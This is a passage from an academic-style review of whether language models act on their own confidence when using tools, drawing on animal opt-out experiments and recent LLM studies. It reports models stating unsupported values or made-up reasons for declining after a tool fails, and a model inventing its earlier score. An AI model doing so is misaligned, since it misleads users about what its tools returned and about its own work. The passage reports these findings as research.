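A model may also recognise that a tool has failed without reporting it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) used 1,024 tasks in which the tool's output was always unusable. In 14.1 percent of responses, the model either stated a value that the output could not support or declined for a made-up reason. The rate fell to 0.87 percent when the model had to begin by writing whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Such a large effect from one sentence suggests that the models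 could usually tell that the tool had failed.

### Ignoring correct results

Models trained in the same way as Li and colleagues' can make the opposite mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to use code for mathematics through reinforcement learning, including ToRL-7B itself and ReTool-32B. In 40 to 60 percent of wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted its program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its reasoning. For each of four models on each of four problem sets, at least 15 percent of errors involved a correct result that the model had ignored. In one case, the program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

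The difference from Yang and colleagues' findings may come from the tasks. Their programs only had to evaluate a single expression, so the model had little to get wrong. In competition mathematics, an interpreter can correctly run a program that solves the wrong problem. The model therefore has to judge its own code, which depends on its skill with the tool.

Xu and colleagues found a measure that gives some information about this skill. They took the probability of the model's most likely choice for each token in a program and calculated the geometric mean of these probabilities, which a few very uncertain tokens can lower noticeably. Programs with higher means tended to follow reasoning that another model judged sounder.

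Xu and colleagues then wrote software that responded to the score. If the score was at least 0.96, the software inserted a sentence in the model's voice expressing confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserted a sentence about improving the code or rethinking the problem. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.8 to 60.0 percent for ToRL-7B and from 61.7 to 69.2 percent for ReTool-32B. Accuracy was lower when the threshold was so low that the model always received the encouraging sentence, or so high that it never did. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the score and not only on the extra prompting.

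A routine program for an easy problem would probably also score highly, so the score may partly reflect the problem's general difficulty. Still, the result suggests that ToRL-7B's probabilities contained useful information about when to trust its code, and that the model did not fully use this information until outside software turned it into an instruction.

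## Simpler rules that mimic self-monitoring, and how animal research tests for them

The third premise is that a signal about the model's own state, rather than a surface cue or some other learned rule, guides its use of tools. Psychologists have argued over the same question about animals since 1995. An animal cannot explain why it avoided a difficult test, so researchers work out which simpler rules would produce the same behaviour, and then design experiments in which those rules would fail.

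Much of the evidence comes from opt-out tasks, in which an animal takes a series of easy and hard tests and may decline some of them. Typically, a correct answer earns a large reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a small, guaranteed reward. An animal that can tell when it is likely to fail should decline mainly the hard tests.

A bottlenose dolphin was the first animal shown to opt out of difficult trials, as Hampton recounts in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). It pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle for low tones, but did so more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz and became hard to tell apart from it. This could mean that the dolphin noticed its own uncertainty, or only that it had learned to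 avoid a certain range of tones.

### Hampton's memory test for monkeys

Crystal (2019) writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that Hampton's 2001 experiment came to be seen as the gold standard in the field. A rhesus monkey saw a clip-art image on a touch screen, waited, and then had to pick out that image from a group of four. The monkey could first decline the test on two thirds of the trials, but had to take it on the rest. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less.

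Researchers can compare an animal's accuracy on tests it chose to take with its accuracy on compulsory ones. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60 of 100 trials and guesses on the other 40, with a one in four chance of being right. If it has to take every test, it will get about 70 right. If it declines 40 tests at random, it will still get about 70 percent of the rest right. If it declines the 40 tests for which it has forgotten the image, it will get all the others right. So declining tests raises an animal's accuracy only if it tends to decline the ones it is more likely to get wrong. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on compulsory ones.

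Hampton then manipulated the monkeys' memory directly by showing no image before the delay on some trials, so they had nothing to remember. The monkeys declined these tests much more often than normal ones, and did so from the first session, as Foote (2010) notes in *Play It Again*. In another experiment, the delay ranged from 12.5 to 200 seconds. One monkey declined more tests after long delays, and its advantage on tests it had chosen appeared mainly at those delays.

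The monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the four test images. An animal that can already see the possible answers may feel drawn to one of them or hesitate between them, and either could affect whether it declines. Deciding early helps only if the test is out of sight. Hampton criticises a later study of orangutans because the animals could already see the test materials when they chose.

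Seeing the test seems to provide extra information. In the 2019 review *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton reports that declining tests improves monkeys' accuracy more when the test is in view than when they have to decide beforehand. A good result with the test in view is therefore weaker evidence that the animal has consulted its memory.

### Four ways to pass an opt-out test

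Hampton's 2009 review sorts the possible explanations into four classes, three of which do not rely on the animal's access to its own state.

An animal may respond to environmental cues, meaning features of the test or its surroundings. The dolphin could have learned that tones just below 2,100 Hz often led to failure, and pressed the third paddle whenever it heard one. To check, Hampton suggests moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the lower tones. A dolphin that declined because it felt uncertain should decline the hard trials in the new range immediately, while one that had learned to avoid particular tones would first have to learn which new tones to avoid.

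The animal's own behaviour can also serve as a cue. The dolphin showed extra movements near the threshold, and monkeys often look back and forth between images before choosing one. An animal may hesitate only because it has no answer, but it could still learn to decline whenever it has hesitated. In an experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys answered, then bet tokens on their answer before finding out whether it was right. They bet more on easy tests. But slow answers were more likely to be wrong and to be followed by a small bet, so the monkeys could have been basing their bets on how quickly they had answered.

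Using speed as a cue could still count as procedural metacognition in Proust's sense, which relies on speed among other features. Hampton's concern is that an observer with a stopwatch could use the same cue.

Response competition can produce behaviour that looks like self-monitoring without any cue for difficulty. Hampton and colleagues hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while a monkey watched. Monkeys that had seen the food go in usually chose that tube at once, while those that had not tended to bend down and look through the tubes first. The monkeys may have known whether they knew where the food was, but response competition could also explain the result. A monkey that has seen the food may be so strongly drawn to the right tube that it does nothing else. Without that pull, it is free to do other things, including looking.

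The fourth class is introspection, which Hampton illustrates by contrasting two questions. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you try to recall it, and you can tell better than anyone else whether you will succeed. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and from what six-year-olds usually ask, and your friend can judge about as well as you can. Hampton calls the information in the first case private and in the second public. An introspecting monkey might detect only that some memory is present, or it might try to recall the image and notice whether it succeeds.

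This is nearly the third premise's distinction between surface cues and a signal about the model's own state, but response competition does not fit neatly on either side. Like the choice of the code marker in the multiplication example, it depends on an internal state, though nothing has to assess that state.

Animals cannot report private information, so Hampton thinks researchers can only argue for introspection by ruling out other explanations. Of the experiments in his review, only the one from 2001 made all three simpler explanations either impossible or unlikely. He considers introspection the most likely explanation of that result, but only tentatively, because there may be other simple mechanisms nobody has thought of.

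### A model that declines hard tests without monitoring

For about a decade, researchers looked for two signs of metacognition in opt-out tasks. As tests get harder, the animal should decline more of them, and it should do better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones by a growing margin. In 2008, J. David Smith's group, which had also run the dolphin experiment, showed that a simple mathematical model could produce both patterns. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), then applied the model to many published experiments, including one in which they had reported metacognition in rats.

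Their rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. There were eight durations, and those in the middle were the hardest. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three. (A rat that guessed between the two levers would also earn three pellets on average, so declining offered it certainty but no extra food.)

In the model, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest response. Suppose the strength of "short" is 1.00 for the shortest noise and shrinks by 30 percent with each step towards the longest. It is then 0.70 at step 2, 0.49 at step 3, 0.34 at step 4 and 0.24 at step 5. The strength of "long" mirrors this, so it is 0.24 at step 4 and 0.34 at step 5. The strength of declining is always 0.40, because it has always earned the same reward.

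Now suppose the rat hears the right duration only half the time, and otherwise hears it as one step too short or one step too long, each a quarter of the time. When a noise at step 4 sounds like step 3, "short" has a strength of 0.49 and declining has 0.40, so the rat correctly answers "short". When the noise sounds like step 4 or 5, both answers have a strength of 0.34 or less, so the rat declines. If it cannot decline, it still answers "short" when it hears step 4, but it wrongly answers "long" when it hears step 5.

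| Actual duration | Tests declined | Correct on compulsory tests | Correct on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Step 3 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Step 4 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The model shows both signs of metacognition, although nothing in it estimates whether an answer will be right. Declining becomes more common as the test gets harder, and an advantage on chosen tests appears at the hardest step. The tendency to decline does not depend on the noise, and it exceeds the other tendencies on hard trials only because they are weak there.

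Crystal and Foote argue that a fading memory can play the same role in Hampton's experiment. Suppose the memory of an image starts at a strength of 1 and halves every 50 seconds. Its strength will be 0.71 after 25 seconds, 0.25 after 100 and 0.06 after 200. If declining has a constant strength of 0.30, the monkey will take the test after 25 seconds and decline it after 100 or 200. When no image appears, the monkey's most recent image is from the previous trial. That memory has had even longer to fade, so the monkey declines again.

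Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in their own *Metacognition in animals*, found that another simple model, based on familiar learning principles, also produced both signs in most of the tasks they considered. These results show that the signs can occur without metacognition, but not that the animals worked as the models do. Crystal describes the purpose of such models in much the same way.

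The argument is also less convincing for Hampton's monkeys than for the rats' noises. When a monkey decided whether to take the test, the image it remembered was not on the screen. The alternative to declining was to touch a symbol that led to the test. So the model works only if a strong memory of, say, a bird picture makes the monkey touch an unrelated symbol. A monkey could learn this, since touching the symbol leads to a reward when its memory is strong. But it would then be using the strength of its memory as a cue for deciding whether to be tested, which is very close to what Hampton means by introspection. Crystal and Foote would still deny that this is metacognition, because the monkey uses its memory of the image and not a further representation of that memory. The two sides largely agree about what guides the choice but disagree about what to call it, which is a question for the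 fourth premise.

### What each control excludes

Some defenders of animal metacognition have tested whether declining to answer transfers to new tasks. The betting monkeys in Kornell and colleagues' experiment continued to bet sensibly when they switched from judging what they could see to judging what they remembered. This rules out a rule tied to particular images, but not a rule about speed, because answers are likely to be slow on difficult trials in both tasks. Response competition also remains possible, since an animal without an answer will have only a weak inclination to give one, whatever the task. Hampton describes monkeys' transfer between different kinds of task as at least weak.

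Another approach is to remove the reward for declining. In a 2006 experiment by Beran and colleagues, monkeys used a joystick to report whether a display had more or fewer dots than a certain number. Choosing a question mark ended the trial without food or any information about the right answer. The monkeys still chose the question mark mostly on the hardest displays.

Crystal and Foote reply that choosing the question mark still earned food indirectly, because a wrong answer led to a 20-second wait. Suppose a trial takes 5 seconds, and a monkey faces a display on which it can only guess, followed by an easy one. If it guesses, the two trials will on average earn 1.5 pellets and take 20 seconds, or 4.5 pellets a minute. If it skips the hard display, it will earn one pellet in 10 seconds, or 6 a minute. In Crystal and Foote's simulation of the experiment, a moderate tendency to skip also earned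 the most food. The monkeys had also earned food in the past by moving the joystick in the direction of the question mark.

Researchers have also made it harder to learn which displays lead to failure. In a study by Smith's group, monkeys judged whether displays were sparse or dense, and received no feedback until they had finished four trials. They then got all their rewards first and all their penalties afterwards, so they could not easily link an outcome to a particular display. One of the monkeys tested used the question mark most often near the difficult middle of the range. This feedback makes it hard to learn a rule such as "skip displays of medium density", but the monkeys still learned to classify sparse and dense displays, and were less accurate near the middle. If their inclination towards either answer was weak there, a constant tendency to skip would be stronger than both, as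 in the rat example.

These controls don't rule out response competition, because it doesn't require the animal to learn which tests are hard. Difficulty makes the ordinary answers weaker, so the animal takes the other option by default. Researchers usually exclude this explanation by separating the decision from the test in time, having the animal either decide beforehand, as in Hampton's experiment, or bet afterwards. But in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), where monkeys judged which of two images had appeared first in a list of five, the option to decline appeared together with the test. The monkeys avoided difficult comparisons, but with this timing, response competition could explain why.

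Changing the value of the reward is another way to test for competition. If a monkey that knows where the food is fails to look only because it is eager to reach for it, better food should make it more eager and even less likely to look. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that apes and macaques did not show this pattern. In one experiment, apes looked more often when the reward was more attractive, even when they had no need to look. This counts against competition, but Subias and colleagues caution that apes may just enjoy looking at good food.

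Evidence is more persuasive when an animal's judgement of uncertainty changes more than its performance. If animals declined only because their answer was weak, anything that changed how often they declined should also change how well they answered. Hampton cites an experiment in which a simultaneous second task disrupted monkeys' judgements of uncertainty more than it disrupted the discrimination they were judging. Subias and colleagues also describe studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These monkeys had the relevant memory or perception but behaved as though they did not. Both results suggest that the judgement depends partly on a separate process, but they do not show that this process represents the monkey's knowledge as knowledge.

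Monkeys can also misjudge their own performance. They were more confident about high-contrast images, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. Ferrigno et al. (2019) conclude that monkeys' confidence, like people's, rests partly on conspicuous features of what they see. This suggests that an animal that relies on surface cues may still be monitoring itself. Subias and colleagues similarly point out that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, and nobody concludes from this that people lack metacognition.

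If each experiment controls for only one simple rule, a different simple rule might still explain each result. For example, monkeys could use speed in a betting task and competition in the tube task. Basile, Hampton and colleagues tested several explanations against each other in a single study, *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys* (2015). Hampton later cited it in support of the view that monkeys can use private signals as well as public ones. Crystal, who remains sceptical, considers this kind of work more productive than looking for flaws in particular simple models or declaring that a consensus has emerged.

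In her dissertation, Foote looked for a result that metacognition would predict and the response-strength model would not. Her rats again classified noises as short or long. On some trials they could choose to hear the noise again before answering, and on others they had to. If rats choose a repeat when they know they are in a poor state to answer, chosen repeats should happen mostly when they are in that state, while compulsory repeats happen regardless of it. Rats should therefore do worse on difficult noises after a chosen repeat than after a compulsory one. They did, and Foote's simulation supported the conclusion that the response-strength model could not explain this result.

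A more elaborate competition model might explain the result, though. If a distracted rat is less inclined to press either answer lever, it will press the lever for a repeat more often and then answer badly, even if it doesn't know that it is distracted. In 2019 Crystal, who supervised Foote's dissertation, was still calling for new procedures whose results only metacognition can explain.

According to Subias and colleagues, most researchers now accept that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple associative learning cannot fully explain their behaviour. In rhesus monkeys, the evidence against associative explanations is fairly strong, at least for those that rely on rules about particular stimuli. There is less evidence against response competition, and it comes from fewer kinds of experiment.

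### The same rules in a model that writes code

A tool call is more like looking into the tubes than declining a test, because the model gets new information and still has to answer. Even so, Hampton's three simpler classes all have counterparts in code use. Environmental cues have two counterparts, because a language model reads both the question and instructions about how to handle it.

| Class of rule | Counterpart in code use | What would count against it |
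|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue in the question | Write code if the question contains long numbers | Code use follows this model's own failures when the length of the numbers does not |
| Environmental cue in the prompt | Write as much or as little code as the instructions suggest | Code use varies appropriately between problems under identical instructions |
| The model's own behaviour | Write code after a long or hesitant passage, or stop after one call | The model chooses well before it has written anything |
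| Response competition | Write code if no single answer is stronger than the tendency to write code | The tendency to write code itself rises when the model is likely to fail |

Questions without long numbers have other cues, such as a request to count all the arrangements of some objects. A model can learn many such cues, so showing that it does not use one does little to rule out that it uses others.

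Instructions probably explain how often a model uses code better than they explain which problems it uses code for. ToRL prompted its model to write programs, while Metis prompted its model to avoid unnecessary tool calls. Each used the same prompt for every problem, so the prompt alone cannot explain why a model wrote code for one problem and not another, though it can contribute when combined with competition.

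Suppose a model gives each possible continuation a score and the software always picks the highest. On three problems, the model's best text answer scores 0.9, 0.35 and 0.2. If writing code scores 0.4 on all three, the model will write code for the second and third. If a new instruction or further training lowers that score to 0.3 on all three, the model will write code only for the third, where its text answer is weakest. This looks like better judgement about when to use tools, but only the model's general tendency to write code has changed. Code suppression could therefore become selective without any self-monitoring.

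Competition between actions can also look like hesitation. If a model is about equally likely to write code or answer directly, and the software samples from those probabilities, the model will write code in some runs and answer in text in others. An observer might take this variation as a sign that the model is unsure whether it needs help, but it could also occur on a problem that the model solves every time.

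A model's own text is a much richer behavioural cue than an animal's hesitation. After writing "wait, that can't be right", a model may write code because checks often followed such phrases in its training data. The text also includes any tool call the model has already made, and a habit of stopping after one call needs no other cue.

Asking a model to choose before it writes anything would remove these textual cues, much as Hampton removed hesitation between images by having monkeys choose before they saw the test. But the model would already have read the question, like the orangutans that could see the test materials, so cues in the question would remain. Competition between answers might remain too, because the model could already be inclined towards one by the time it finished reading.

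Success on a new kind of problem is weaker evidence of self-monitoring in a language model than in a monkey, unless the problem is hard for that particular model in a way that people have not described. A monkey has to learn by experience which images or tones are difficult, so if it immediately declines the hard trials in a new task, it cannot be following a learned rule about that task's stimuli. A language model was trained on textbooks that mark their harder exercises and on articles about what language models do badly. It may therefore already have a rule for a task on which nobody has trained it to use tools.

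In other respects, models are easier to study. A monkey may learn from every trial, so Hampton and colleagues presented few critical tests in the tube experiment. A researcher can run a model on the same problem a thousand times without changing its weights to measure how often it succeeds with and without code. The researcher can also record the strengths of the competing responses, which in animal research are only assumptions in a mathematical model. The researcher could then tell whether something like Carruthers's gatekeeper makes the model more likely to use code, although the length of the numbers could still trigger that mechanism.

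## Whether language models act on their own confidence

Several researchers have adapted the opt-out tasks of animal research to language models. In these experiments, the model has no tools and can answer a question, decline it or hand it to someone else, so only its chance of answering correctly matters. The results are still relevant to the third premise, because a model that uses a signal of its own confidence to decline a question could use the same signal to decide when to write code.

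Two of the main studies report that models act on their own confidence. Another finds that a model's description of its own abilities fits other models about as well as it fits that model. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether models are capable of genuine metacognition or only reproduce memorised patterns.

### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, devised the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. Each model first took a baseline test, so Ackerman knew which questions it could answer. The game prompt included an invented record of how the teammate had done on 50 other questions. During the game, Ackerman never asked the model how confident it was, so the results do not depend on self-reports.

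Seventeen models played the game with difficult science questions and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model could do fairly well by passing on whatever looks hard, so Ackerman controlled statistically for surface cues, including topic, answer type, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

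With these cues held constant, the correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and keeping it in the game was at most 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Many of the correlations were reliably above zero, and newer models tended to do better.

Earlier correctness is a harsh standard, however, because even a model that acts perfectly on its confidence will keep questions it is confidently wrong about. Ackerman therefore also measured the entropy of the model's baseline answers, which is low when one option gets nearly all the probability and highest when all options get the same. A model that acts on its confidence should keep a question if it gives one option 97 percent, and pass if it gives each of four options 25 percent, whichever answer is correct. The correlation between entropy and passing reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

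Surface cues often predicted whether a model would pass on a question at least as well as either measure did. But nearly 30 percent of the cues that made a model significantly more likely to pass were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models tended to pass on factual questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those.

The models also gained little from whatever self-knowledge they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two members alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. Some models tended not to pass questions to their teammate even when it had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always kept more questions than they should have. When the prompt left room for explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its own earlier score, giving it as 11 out of 50 in one response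 and 32 out of 50 in others.

The standard game does not rule out response competition, because the possible answers compete directly with the option to pass. To test for it, Ackerman had some models first write only whether they would answer or pass, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. They still tended to pass on questions they were unsure about, but the effect was smaller.

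This makes simple competition less likely, because a strong inclination towards, say, option C now has to make the model write an unrelated word meaning "I will answer". Hampton's monkeys similarly had to touch a symbol to take a memory test, but unlike the models, they had not yet seen the test when they chose.

### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's other game, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question from the baseline test, tells the model (truthfully or not) that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

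Models also change their answers for no good reason. In the Delegate Game, their answers differed from their baseline answers on nearly 30 percent of the questions they did not delegate. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version of the Second Chance Game, in which the model is told that its earlier response "was lost in transmission" and is asked to choose again. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 percent when told that it was wrong, the difference is 30 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.38. The best models scored about half the possible maximum.

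A model could also score well by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. If it chose at random, its new answers would be no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong. If it picked implausible options, it would rarely choose its original runner-up, and if it answered more erratically, its probabilities would be more widely spread. Only the results of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 fitted none of these strategies on both multiple-choice sets.

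Models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simulates its own answer, because a confident answer should be the easiest to predict and avoid. Perhaps telling a model that it was wrong makes its leading answer somewhat less likely, which is enough to change the answer when two options are close but not when one is far ahead. The change would then depend on how strongly the model already favoured each option, without the model separately predicting its own answer.

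### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured four models' confidence before giving them the option to abstain. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the model had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. In the second phase, the model saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

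GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain far better than anything else the researchers measured. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by almost two thirds. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the strongest of ten measures of the question's wording.

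The comparison with difficulty is of limited use because Kumaran and colleagues defined difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. This score reflects GPT-4o's own ability, so it cannot separate GPT-4o's confidence from difficulty that all models share. The result does suggest that GPT-4o's choices followed its confidence much more closely than its actual ability, as people's choices did in Boldt and Gilbert's reminder experiment. For Gemma 3 27B, the same score measures how hard the question is for a different model, and it still predicted abstention alongside Gemma's own confidence.

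The control for wording is also incomplete, since the ten measures captured only 23 percent of the variation in a standard numerical representation of the questions. Gemma's activations provide better evidence that its confidence doesn't come from cues in the question. A probe could recover almost nothing about Gemma's confidence at the end of the question, before the options, but a probe after the options explained up to 58 percent of the variation in confidence. So the confidence seems to arise when the model processes the possible answers, although the options could contain cues of their own.

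Abstaining did not help GPT-4o much. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 percent on the questions it answered, although it declined to answer more than half of the full set. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same as in the first phase, it would have got about 60 percent of the declined questions right.

Competition between the options could again explain why low confidence led to abstention, if the fifth option has the same appeal on every question. Kumaran and colleagues report two further results that might count against this explanation.

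Kumaran and colleagues also measured what they call verbal confidence. In a separate run, each model was given its own answer and rated its confidence in it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability-based measure and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure improved the prediction of abstention when added to the other. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that abstention depends on more than the strength of the answers, and possibly on a separate evaluation of them. But the same result would appear if both measures were imprecise measurements of a single quantity, because combining them would give a better estimate than either does alone.

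The other result comes from a phase in which the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence mattered about as much as the threshold. But it followed the instruction only loosely. When it was 80 percent confident and the threshold was about 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, even though the instruction was to answer. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Competition could produce this pattern too, if a higher threshold makes the fifth option more attractive on every question.

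### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstaining

To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's activations. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a strong preference for answering over abstaining and 25 with only a slight one. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a "high confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted this direction in the model's middle layers while it processed 500 other questions.

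Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

The main weakness is how the researchers chose the 50 questions. They ranked questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining:

| Average probability | High-confidence questions | Low-confidence questions | Difference |
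|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Abstaining | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 |

The two groups therefore differed both in Gemma's confidence in an answer and in how much it favoured abstaining. The steering direction may include a push towards or away from the fifth option, which would change the abstention rate even if confidence had no influence on it. Kumaran and colleagues chose this method because steering directions usually work best in the situation they were taken from. Using a direction from the first phase, where Gemma could not abstain, would be a cleaner test of whether confidence affects abstention.

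Kumaran and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate step, to compare two ways the steering might work. Steering might shift probability from abstaining to the real answers, which they call confidence redistribution. Or it might change Gemma's policy, so that the model is more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to redistribution and 26.2 percent to policy, and concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

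However, their measure of redistribution is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The measure is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The software always picks Gemma's most probable option, so Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best answer.

Without steering, Gemma's average probabilities were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. If steering changed these values to 0.29 and 0.33 on a question, the measure would be −0.08 − 0.08 = −0.16. The best answer's lead of 0.12 would become a deficit of 0.04, and Gemma would abstain. Any intervention that makes Gemma switch to abstaining must produce a shift like this, even if it only makes the fifth option more attractive. The figure of 67.1 percent therefore cannot show that steering acted on confidence.

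The experiment establishes that a direction associated with confidence strongly affects whether Gemma abstains, which a correlation alone could not show. It leaves open how much of that effect comes from confidence itself.

### Twenty models judge themselves

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence carries information specific to that model. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, item by item, what it can do, beyond what is true of models in general and without trying the task. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

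Their main measure, pairwise calibration, tests whether the more confident of two models is also the more successful one. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate overall. On 20 questions only A says that it can answer, and on another 20 only B does. The table shows two ways this could turn out, with invented figures:

| Who says yes | Only A is right | Only B is right | Both or neither are right |
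|---|---|---|---|
| *Models know their own strengths* | | | |
| Only A | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Only B | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| *Models do not* | | | |
| Only A | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Only B | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Moran and Whiting summarise such results with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For these 40 questions, tau is about 0.56 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A and B need to be equally accurate. Suppose instead that A is stronger, and that both models judge difficulty in exactly the same way. A says yes to easy and medium questions, while B says yes only to easy ones. If A gets the medium questions right and B gets them wrong, then whenever their confidence differs, the more confident model does better. But each model can produce this result with only a shared scale of difficulty and a single cut-off, without any information about its particular strengths.

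The real values were close to zero. Average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD (factual questions), 0.025 on Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), and 0.072 on MathBench (also mathematics). These effects were statistically significant, but they disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's judgements of its own abilities fit Gemini's results about as well as they fit Claude's.

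The exception arose because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a MathBench problem, often started solving it. The effect came mainly from pairs with only one reasoning model, for which the median tau was 0.129. Moran and Whiting do not count this as individuated metacognition because they are looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on attempting the problem.

For tool use, that exclusion is debatable. A reasoning model can attempt 4,837 × 926 in text, get two different results, and then write code to compute the product. This would be monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, even if the model had not predicted that the multiplication would be difficult.

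Moran and Whiting also asked one typical model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) the same yes-or-no questions 20 times. They then tested whether its own replies or the average judgement of all the models better predicted its success. The average did better in six of seven comparisons. On SQuAD, for example, it predicted Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own replies. This is weaker evidence than the pairwise results, because averaging many judgements reduces noise, so the average could predict better even if each model's replies contained a little information about its own abilities.

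The yes-or-no format may also miss some self-knowledge. A model that is 95 percent sure it can answer and one that is 60 percent sure will probably both output yes, so the measure won't distinguish between them.

### One signal, many models

These findings are compatible if each model acts on its own confidence, and that confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. Suppose two students learned from the same textbook, which explains one topic badly. Each is unsure about that topic and skips exam questions on it. Each acts on their own doubts, but either student's doubts would predict both students' mistakes equally well. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may be uncertain about many of the same questions.

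Part of the disagreement may also come from what the researchers measured. Ackerman used choices and token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues used mainly token probabilities, and Moran and Whiting used what models said. Stated confidence can miss information in the model. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their answers depended more on surface cues than their choices in the Delegate Game did, and were usually less closely related to entropy.

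The internal signals that predict whether a model will answer correctly are not very specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. On full test sets, probes on a model's own activations usually did no better than the best alternative.

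This could be because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics questions. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5 percent better than the other model's activations did, but they still had no advantage in mathematics. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a test with a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

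The finding for mathematics matters most for ToRL, whose models also used code to solve mathematics problems. If a model's success can be predicted no better from its own activations than from another model's, then writing code on the problems it would fail without it cannot show that the model relies on private information. The model may still act on its own signal, even if that signal contains nothing unique, but this is much harder to distinguish from a good judgement of how hard the problem is.

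In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) also found that models had no advantage over other models in predicting their own correctness. After training, Llama3-70B was 77.6 percent accurate at predicting whether it would answer a question correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2 percent accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because Llama answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well. The researchers found the same lack of advantage in other tests, including some without training.

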